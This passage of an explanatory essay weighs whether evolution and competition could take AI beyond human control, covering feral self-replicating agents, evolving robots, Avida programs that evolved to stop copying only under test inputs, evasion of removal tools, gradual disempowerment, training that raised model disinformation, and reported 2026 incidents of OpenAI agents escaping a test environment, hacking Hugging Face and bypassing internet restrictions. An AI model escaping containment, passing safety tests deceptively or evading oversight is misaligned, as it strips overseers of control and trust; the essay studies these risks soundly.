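It is still a step towards greater autonomy, though in producing variants rather than selecting them. A language model does work that a human engineer would otherwise do, and it can continue without pause as long as somebody pays for the computers. By Boudry and Friederich's standards, this could even make the process less Darwinian, because the changes are deliberate rather than random. For open evolution, the researchers would also have to give up control of selection and reproduction. For example,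 an agent could earn money, rent computers with it, and leave as many descendants as it could afford. This would need only a small change to the software, since the parts that write and store new agents already exist, but people would have to allow the software to do far more than they do now.

Controlling the tests doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *The artificial life lesson*, adaptivesoftware describes how GenProg, an evolutionary program, produced a solution that deleted the target file, after which every program received a perfect score. The researchers fully controlled reproduction and still got something they didn't want. A breeder gets whatever the test rewards, which is a good reason to worry about badly designed tests, but it doesn't make the selection blind.

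### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

In a PNAS commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the estimate of how close it was "overstated". In their reply, Müller and colleagues pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that this copying did not result from evolution, but said it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

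Natural selection requires copying, which may be the hardest of its requirements for people to take away once a program has it. The copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on, and keep reproducing for many generations. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition, that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. If "completely" includes making chips, that is a long way off. But software can evolve on computers that people build and repair, just as a parasite can evolve in a host that feeds it.

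In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader who commented on Boudry's later essay thought the incident had already made his argument out of date, because the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of what its agents do, but it would be evidence of natural selection only if modified copies of the agents had survived and made more copies.

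In their April article, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled how AI reproduces. Müller and colleagues answer that he misread the comparison, which was about prevention. In their view, scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

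They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry says such appeals often ignore the harm from going without a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel. But he is open to a narrower version for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

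He also thinks it plausible that feral AI is bound to appear eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. He expects it to cause a long contest between attackers and defenders, much like the one over computer viruses, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones.

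## Could machines of low intelligence be dangerous if they reproduce and evolve?

The feral programs that Boudry expects would descend from systems that can already plan and write code. Natural selection doesn't require those abilities, since it also acts on bacteria and bare RNA. If simple machines could cause a catastrophe just by multiplying and evolving, intelligence would not be necessary for catastrophic risk.

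In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) write that evolving robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because they would have bodies. As with ants and wasps, their numbers and cooperation could matter more than what each could do alone.

Each robot in such a population has a digital specification that works like DNA. Software makes a new specification by copying one with random changes or by mixing those of two parents, and automated equipment builds the robot it describes. Robots that do their job well have more offspring. People design this process but not the individual robots, so they have less influence over the result than ordinary engineers do.

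Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. The first is multiplication, in which robots become so numerous that they use up local space, energy or raw materials, as locusts strip fields although no single locust is a threat. The second is maladaptation, in which selection for a task favours a harmful way of doing it. Robots might take houses apart for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in extreme cases harm people who got in their way. The third is domination, in which robots become superior to people and start to arrange human lives, as parents do for children.

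Domination is mostly a different problem, because robots that understood situations better than people would not have low intelligence. Maladaptation has the most evidence behind it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues think that selecting for something other than what one intended is probably the most common surprise in the field. But a few robots that dismantle walls are only a nuisance. A catastrophe would require a great many of them, so the argument depends mainly on the robots multiplying.

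### Could people control robots that reproduce?

Eiben and colleagues propose three ways to keep control. People could restrict reproduction to a central facility, where they could limit the number of robots built each day, test new robots before release and halt reproduction with an off switch. Simulations could predict where evolution was heading and, like weather forecasts, could be useful without being exact, though Eiben and colleagues say modelling robot evolution in the real world is currently beyond reach. Engineers could also give robots safe values, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the facility.

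They concede that robots could evolve ways around all of these. They think robots are very unlikely to find another way to reproduce, and suggest making them depend on an ingredient that people supply. They consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. A compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's, could partly prevent this. Values could change over the generations like any other feature, so somebody would have to check that each new robot still had them.

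People could also become fond of the robots. If big eyes or endearing sounds led an operator to give a robot extra energy, or to hesitate to switch it off, robots with those features would leave more offspring. The robots wouldn't have to intend this or understand why it worked.

Physical reproduction is still far from the locust scenario. In 2005, researchers demonstrated robots that could build replicas of themselves from modules, but the replicas were identical, so they couldn't evolve. By 2019, another project had automated the construction of robots from evolved specifications. In systems like this, robot arms combined 3D-printed body parts with ready-made processors, batteries, motors and sensors, because no 3D printer could make a complete working robot. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that could reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously to appear within a decade.

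Later work describes similar limits. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) says that researchers still design the replicator by hand, although it cites a recent system of real robots that models death, rebirth and breeding. Sibanda and Nitschke (2025) report in *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life* that digital creatures keep evolving in simulations, but bioengineered synthetic organisms don't yet keep adapting as tasks and environments change.

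A locust makes more locusts out of leaves, but a robot that can't make a processor can multiply only as fast as people supply processors. Until robots can make their own, people could stop an unwanted population from growing by cutting off its supply of parts.

Fumiya Iida, a roboticist at the University of Cambridge, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015) that evolving robots will always stay within people's expectations and control, because engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how it works. He and his colleagues built a "mother" robot that makes small crawling robots out of one to five motorised plastic cubes, tests them, and bases the next generation on the best ones. The fittest robots in the last generation did their task twice as fast as the fittest in the first.

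He is clearly right about his own system. The children are too simple to build anything, so people could stop the process by switching off the mother. But his argument that people will always be able to do this is weaker. He says some of the designs surprised him, and he sees no reason why future children couldn't become mothers themselves. If they did, switching off one machine would no longer stop the process.

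### Programs that evolved parasites

Software can already copy itself completely, and researchers have watched it evolve for many generations. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants soon filled the 60,000-instruction memory, and the system then deleted programs to make space. Copying occasionally flipped a bit. Ray set no goal and gave no program a score.

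Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. One kind began with a single changed bit that caused a program to miscalculate where its own code ended. Its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the copying code, but they multiplied by running the copying code of nearby programs.

Hosts that resisted the parasites then evolved, and for long periods the parasites kept reappearing but failed to spread. Occasionally, a longer parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. Ray describes on his web page *immunity* how the advantage passed back and forth between hosts and parasites. Another kind of program made parasites copy it instead of themselves, which drove them to extinction. Its descendants came to need neighbours of the same kind to reproduce, and cheats then evolved that exploited this dependence.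 None of these programs had anything like intelligence, and Ray had designed only the first one.

An experiment in Avida, a similar system, is more relevant to human control. Avida programs that perform certain tasks run faster, and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues recount that the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study a different trait and needed to stop copying speed from improving. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

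Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then spread. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed down each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

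A system can evolve to pass a safety test without any ability to plan. The Avida programs understood nothing, but some mutations happened to make a program stop on the test inputs, and only programs with those mutations survived Ofria's filter. If a language model behaved well only during tests, people might suspect it of understanding what the tests were for.

Simple robots have evolved something similar to deception. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, had to find food and avoid poison. Each robot had a blue light. When robots had evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots sometimes evolved to turn on their lights near the poison.

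These experiments show that blind selection can produce exploitation and evasion in very simple machines. They don't show how often it does, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions. They also don't show that such programs could survive on ordinary computers. Ray designed Tierra's programming language so that programs would often still work after a random change. He wrote that almost any random change to a program in the machine code of real computers breaks it.

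The programs in Tierra and Avida had no means of harming anyone either. Ray compared his to the text in a word processor, since the real computer treated them only as data. He set it up this way partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Ofria's first two attempts failed, but he eventually succeeded because he could measure every program and delete any of them. Nobody can do that with programs on millions of other people's computers.

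### Why imperfect containment selects for resistance

The programs that survived Ofria's filter were the ones it was worst at detecting. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research treats this as a general rule in its account of the *Evolvable AI* article. Imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria and pesticides for resistant pests.

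Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them are resistant to a removal tool. The tool deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. After each round of deletion, the survivors of both types multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again.

| Round | Share of all copies deleted | Resistant share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
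| 2 | 98.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 93% |
| 4 | 53.6% | 99.8% |

In every round, half of the resistant copies survive but only 1% of the ordinary ones do, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises fiftyfold. After two rounds, a fifth of the copies would be resistant, but anyone who watched only the number of deletions would see little wrong.

Resistance could have a drawback, such as slower copying, but a small drawback wouldn't change the result. In this example, the advantage would disappear only if resistant copies no more than doubled in the time ordinary copies multiplied a hundredfold.

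The timing matters much more. If people ran the tool again immediately, before the survivors could multiply, the 100 resistant copies would fall to 50, then 25, and after seven rounds fewer than one would be left on average. Population size matters too. If there were only 1,000 copies at the start, there would be about a 10% chance that any were resistant.

Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it removes copies faster than they can return and starts while there are few of them. People eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. The rule is still a good reason to distrust a measure that works very well at first but leaves a large population that can regrow. It is also why a central facility for robots would be more useful before any robots could reproduce elsewhere than after.

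A program that is hard to delete may still do no harm beyond occupying some memory. The HUN-REN Centre argues that an efficient replicator would eventually cause harm, because AI systems and people share resources and it would divert some that people need to survive. For that to happen, the population of replicators would have to keep growing until it competed with people for something essential, and it would have to be able to take it. Selection may also work against some kinds of harm. A reader of Boudry's blog points out that a parasite closely tied to one host usually does better if the host stays alive. Similarly, a program that shut down the power grid would also shut down the computers it was running on.

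### Invasive species and self-replicating nanotechnology

An unintelligent replicator can cause mass death. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent animals. Potato blight, a fungus-like organism that reached Ireland in 1845, is a closer match for the fear about shared resources. It can't infect people, but it destroyed the crop that much of the population lived on, and about a million people died. Inadequate government relief made the famine much worse.

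Invasive animals can also be very hard to remove. In 1859, a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and by the middle of the twentieth century there were hundreds of millions. In 1950, scientists introduced the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The rabbits then evolved resistance, milder strains of the virus spread, and the population partly recovered. This resembles the calculation above, though the virus also evolved.

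Rabbits and blight are good evidence that a replicator can cause a catastrophe without intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could become such a replicator, because they arrived with everything they needed to reproduce and could feed on what was already growing where they landed.

The engineer Eric Drexler once thought that machines able to reproduce might be dangerous even without intelligence. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of material. He warned that tough replicators of this kind could spread through the natural world and destroy it, a scenario usually called "grey goo".

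Drexler later revised this view. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that building things molecule by molecule wouldn't require free-living replicators, because fixed factories would be simpler and more efficient. They thought a machine that could copy itself and find its own materials and energy in the wild would be very difficult to engineer, so nobody was likely to make one by accident. They were more concerned about people deliberately using the technology to make weapons.

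The revision shows only that manufacturers would have little reason to build such replicators, not that they are impossible. Manufacturers would also have little reason to make most robots self-replicating, since a factory can build robots more cheaply than robots could build one another. The exceptions are robots for places that a factory can't easily supply. Eiben and colleagues expect people to want evolving robots in deep mines, on the sea floor and on other planets, where the robots could adapt without direct supervision. It would also be hardest in those places to require that every robot come from a central facility.

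### Do computer worms evolve?

Computer viruses and worms are the closest existing example of machines that spread without anyone's permission. A virus attaches itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads across networks by itself. Boudry calls them a natural experiment. They have circulated since the 1980s and can now attack billions of computers, yet they haven't taken over the internet or come close to destroying civilisation. One of his readers gives a reason to expect this to continue: every processor has an owner who wants to use it for something else.

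This is good evidence that self-copying alone doesn't lead to catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about evolution. Boudry says viruses and worms have been constantly mutating, but Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, distinguish between changes in how a virus looks and changes in what it does. Many viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition, but every version behaves the same way, so defenders who learn to recognise that behaviour can catch them all. More than 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had designed all of them.

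The main obstacle to evolution, which Ray identified, is that ordinary machine code tolerates very few mutations. In research systems such as Avida, anywhere from several to tens of per cent of mutations leave a program that still works. But Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a few cases in which random damage to a computer virus produced a new variant that could still spread and that security software missed. These cases show that useful variation can arise by chance, but not that it accumulates over many generations.

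Redesign by people can look like evolution. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malicious software to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another. New kinds appeared as computers changed, as malicious programs competed with one another and as antivirus software improved. There is selection, because criminals keep and copy what works. But people supply the new designs, so a worm stops improving when its programmers lose interest.

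We therefore can't tell from the record of worms what would happen if programs could improve without their authors. Iliopoulos and colleagues think such programs are possible and could evolve quickly. In a long-running laboratory experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance. A computer virus could go through that many generations in a few weeks at most, while robots that took a day to build would need 86 years. Iliopoulos and colleagues also think it entirely possible that evolution would mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology.

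Language models could make real code much easier to evolve, because their edits are far more likely than random changes to leave a working program. But a worm that relied on a language model to rewrite its code would no longer clearly be a machine of low intelligence. It would also need enough computing power to run the model, or access to a model on someone else's computers, and either would give defenders another way to find it and cut it off.

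## Can competition between firms and states cause a catastrophe even if every machine obeys?

In the second form of the selection account, companies, armies and governments compete, and the practice of handing decisions to machines spreads among them. Defenders can hunt down a worm because the owners of the infected computers want it gone, but they would get no such help here, because the owners would have bought the software and come to rely on it.

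In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay about the distant future, Bostrom imagines some agents spending part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as art, friendship and play, while others spend everything on growth. He argues that if nothing restrains the competition, the second group will end up with nearly all the resources, even if nobody wanted that. One of his scenarios leads to what he later called a "Disneyland with no children", a highly productive civilisation in which nobody is conscious. It comes about because minds hand over more and more of their own mental work to specialised modules that do it more efficiently.

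### From delegation to disempowerment

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story that starts much closer to the present. ("Multipolar" means having many powerful actors rather than one.) Software companies sell assistants that can run a business better than its managers do, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. Construction, materials and utility firms that are mostly automated begin to trade with one another, because they can close deals faster than firms that wait for a person. Automated manufacturers supply them with robots. Eventually, this "production web" can operate with no input from anyone outside it.

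For a while, people do well because goods are very cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payouts. This makes the companies hard to challenge under competition law, since courts mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

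Critch tells the story three times. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't change. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and the rest keep going if one wanders off. Likewise, persuading a single company to hold back might change very little.

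The story does not explain in much detail why people would lose their influence over companies and governments, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more.

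If machines did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage. Most families would lose their main source of income, and with it their influence as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil-rich states, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else. In their account, obedience is part of the danger, because soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd and an obedient machine would not.

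Trying to fix one institution can also weaken another. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a payment to every citizen. People can then afford food, but they depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits lobbying against limits, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps more so than now, but have little say over the direction of the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Even the relative form would be a catastrophe if it lasted. In a later post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually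 cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result.

### How this differs from a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given. Unlike a takeover, this doesn't require a machine to pursue a goal that people would try to prevent, or to defeat them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. There would be no obvious time to shut the systems down, and doing so would mean closing hospitals and food suppliers.

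The machines don't need superhuman intelligence either. They only have to be cheaper, faster or more reliable than the people they replace. That is still demanding, because human electricians can go on strike as long as the machines depend on them. The full scenario therefore requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did half the work, the process could stall too.

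Another objection is that the machines in these stories may not really obey. An AI that served a company's shareholders should not use up the air they breathe. It could warn the board of the danger and, as food and water became scarce, spend the company's money on securing them. In Critch's own story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, so his machines aren't perfectly obedient. A critic could conclude that misaligned machines cause the catastrophe and that competition only speeds it up.

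Obedience may not prevent a catastrophe, because competition can push owners to give orders they would rather not give. Suppose a board reviews its AI's decisions every month, and rivals that have dropped such reviews are winning its customers. The board tells the AI to stop asking for approval, and the AI obeys. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the reviews, but a board that kept them alone would keep losing customers. This explains how owners could lose track of what their companies do, but not why owners who can still give orders would let themselves starve.

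The account is more convincing about people who don't own the machines. They could all lose their livelihoods and political influence even if the machines obeyed their owners perfectly. The owners might not be safe for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

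It is also uncertain how quickly companies and countries that support people would lose out to those that don't. Suppose that feeding and housing everyone takes 10% of world output. If output doubled every year and people's needs stayed the same, that share would fall to about 0.01% within ten years. A company or country that kept supporting people would then be at almost no disadvantage. The dangerous period would be early on, when support was still expensive. The disadvantage of keeping people in charge might not shrink in the same way, since waiting for a human decision could become a greater handicap as everything else sped up.

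### Does competition reward harmful behaviour?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI systems to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, the name of an ancient god, to mean competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In one experiment, two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 simulated people, using different biographies. Each simulated person read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

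El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on whichever message most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new items for each job. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, which on average won over the audience slightly more often than rejection fine-tuning. The gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against the original exceeded 50%.

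| Job and type of harmful content | Qwen: gain, in points | Qwen: share of messages, before and after | Llama: gain, in points | Llama: share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
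| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78.

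The clearest trade-off was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation nearly tripled. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success didn't always require disinformation. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentations rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13, and its win rate barely rose.

The abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

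El and Zou tested whether product descriptions that appealed to a language model playing a customer also appealed to people. They showed participants pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result in simulation. This is decent evidence that the training made the pitches more attractive to people, but the experiment covered only one task and one model, and it didn't test whether false claims were the attraction.

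A simulated customer also never receives the watch case, so the customer can't return it, post a bad review or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish fabrications. The results also changed when they replaced the audience's biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 18%, as did populist rhetoric, by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

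The experiment supports one step in the argument, that selecting for success can produce harm nobody asked for. It provides little evidence for the later steps, because no firms competed, no rival copied the winner, and nobody lost control over an institution. The trained models also weren't fully obedient, since they sometimes ignored the instruction to be truthful, so the experiment is closer to a case where a company makes its machine less obedient by training it on what sells.

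### What AI companies have done under pressure

AI developers' behavior provides some evidence about racing. In a policy published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

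Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

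This is close to what the selection account predicts. Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary, then decided it couldn't promise to stop alone. But it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation of pressure. Competition is also a convenient reason for a company that wants to carry on anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell how much competition influenced the decision.

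A few months later, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

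In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

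These decisions refute the claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment. Most followed specific failures that could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so stopping was partly in the companies' own interest. The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, which is too short to show whether a company could hold back for years. And a business that replaces its managers with obedient software has no comparable failure to respond to, because the software is doing what the business wants.

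The companies in these cases were also deciding how fast to build AI, whereas the disempowerment argument is mainly about how much authority other organisations give AI once it exists. If developers built AI more slowly, people would have more time to adapt, but a hospital or a ministry would still have the same reasons to delegate decisions to it.

### Could people change the incentives?

Competitive pressure depends partly on rules that people can change. Suppose two rival companies face the same choice of whether to keep human review of their AI's decisions. The invented figures below are one company's profits.

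| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 10 | 3 |
| Company drops review | 15 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by dropping review. Both therefore drop it and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. Now suppose a regulator fines any company that drops review by 6. If the rival keeps review, a company now earns 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the company earns nothing by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. Both companies therefore keep review and earn 10 each, instead of the 6 they earned without the fine.

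Enforcement matters as much as the rule. If the regulator caught only half the offenders, the expected fine would be 3, and a company whose rival kept review would again do better by dropping it (12 against 10). A fine in one country would also not bind a competitor in another. In one of Critch's retellings, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries loosen their rules or lose significance. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

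The history of labour law gives some reason to be less pessimistic. In 1833, Britain restricted child labour in textile mills, even though mill owners warned that foreign competitors would take their trade. Other industrial countries later passed similar laws. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that states had their own reason to protect people at the time, because they needed healthy workers and soldiers. If they are right, such laws would be easier to win before machines replaced most workers than afterwards.

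Obedient machines might also help people to coordinate. They could draft agreements, check that the parties were keeping them, and work out compromises faster than diplomats can. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated competitors. This is a serious objection to the idea that competition must end badly, because many agreements fail when neither side can verify what the other is doing. But each machine would bargain for its owner. An owner who expected to win would have little reason to ask for a truce, and people with no capable machine might have nobody to bargain for them.

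Markets can also reward safety, as they did with airlines. Critch acknowledges that other industries have had "races to the top" on safety, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. But passengers who avoid a careless airline are protecting their own lives, whereas customers who buy from a fully automated company get a cheaper product and each weaken human influence too slightly to notice.

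Voters might be slow to react for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If that happened, workers' pay would be rising while they still had the power to demand protection, so few of them would see a need for it.

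## Which account do tests, incidents and expert surveys fit?

If people gradually lost influence because companies and governments stopped needing them, the signs would appear over many years in wages, elections and company records. Tests of AI models can't reveal much about that, but they can show how models behave when something goes wrong, which matters for the intelligence account and for selection among machines. If the intelligence account is right, the failures of more capable models should look increasingly like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. If natural selection is already acting on machines, there should be programs that copy themselves and pass on their changes.

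### Do failures become more purposeful as models improve?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right setting for a heater is 20 degrees. A model that always chooses 23 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same error, but only the first behaves as if it had the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

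The researchers usually gave each model at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. When a question was about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

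Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but more erratic errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

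These results count against the idea that more intelligence always makes failures more purposeful. They don't show that erratic failures become more common, because error-incoherence measures only variance's share of total error. If improving a model cuts its squared bias from 5 to 1 and its variance from 5 to 3, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though both kinds of error have fallen.

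A bigger limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks where the training objective roughly matched what people wanted. If developers rewarded the wrong thing, a more capable model would get closer to the wrong target. In the heater example, a model rewarded for choosing 23 degrees would settle on 23 more reliably as it improved. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate.

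Erratic failures also matter less when many attempts can be combined. Averaging independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged, and the researchers confirmed this with groups of up to 32 answers. They add that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, which can't be undone. But agents that communicate could do something similar by trying many approaches and copying whichever worked. A group could then pursue an aim steadily even if each member was unreliable.

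### The Hugging Face break-in

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis.

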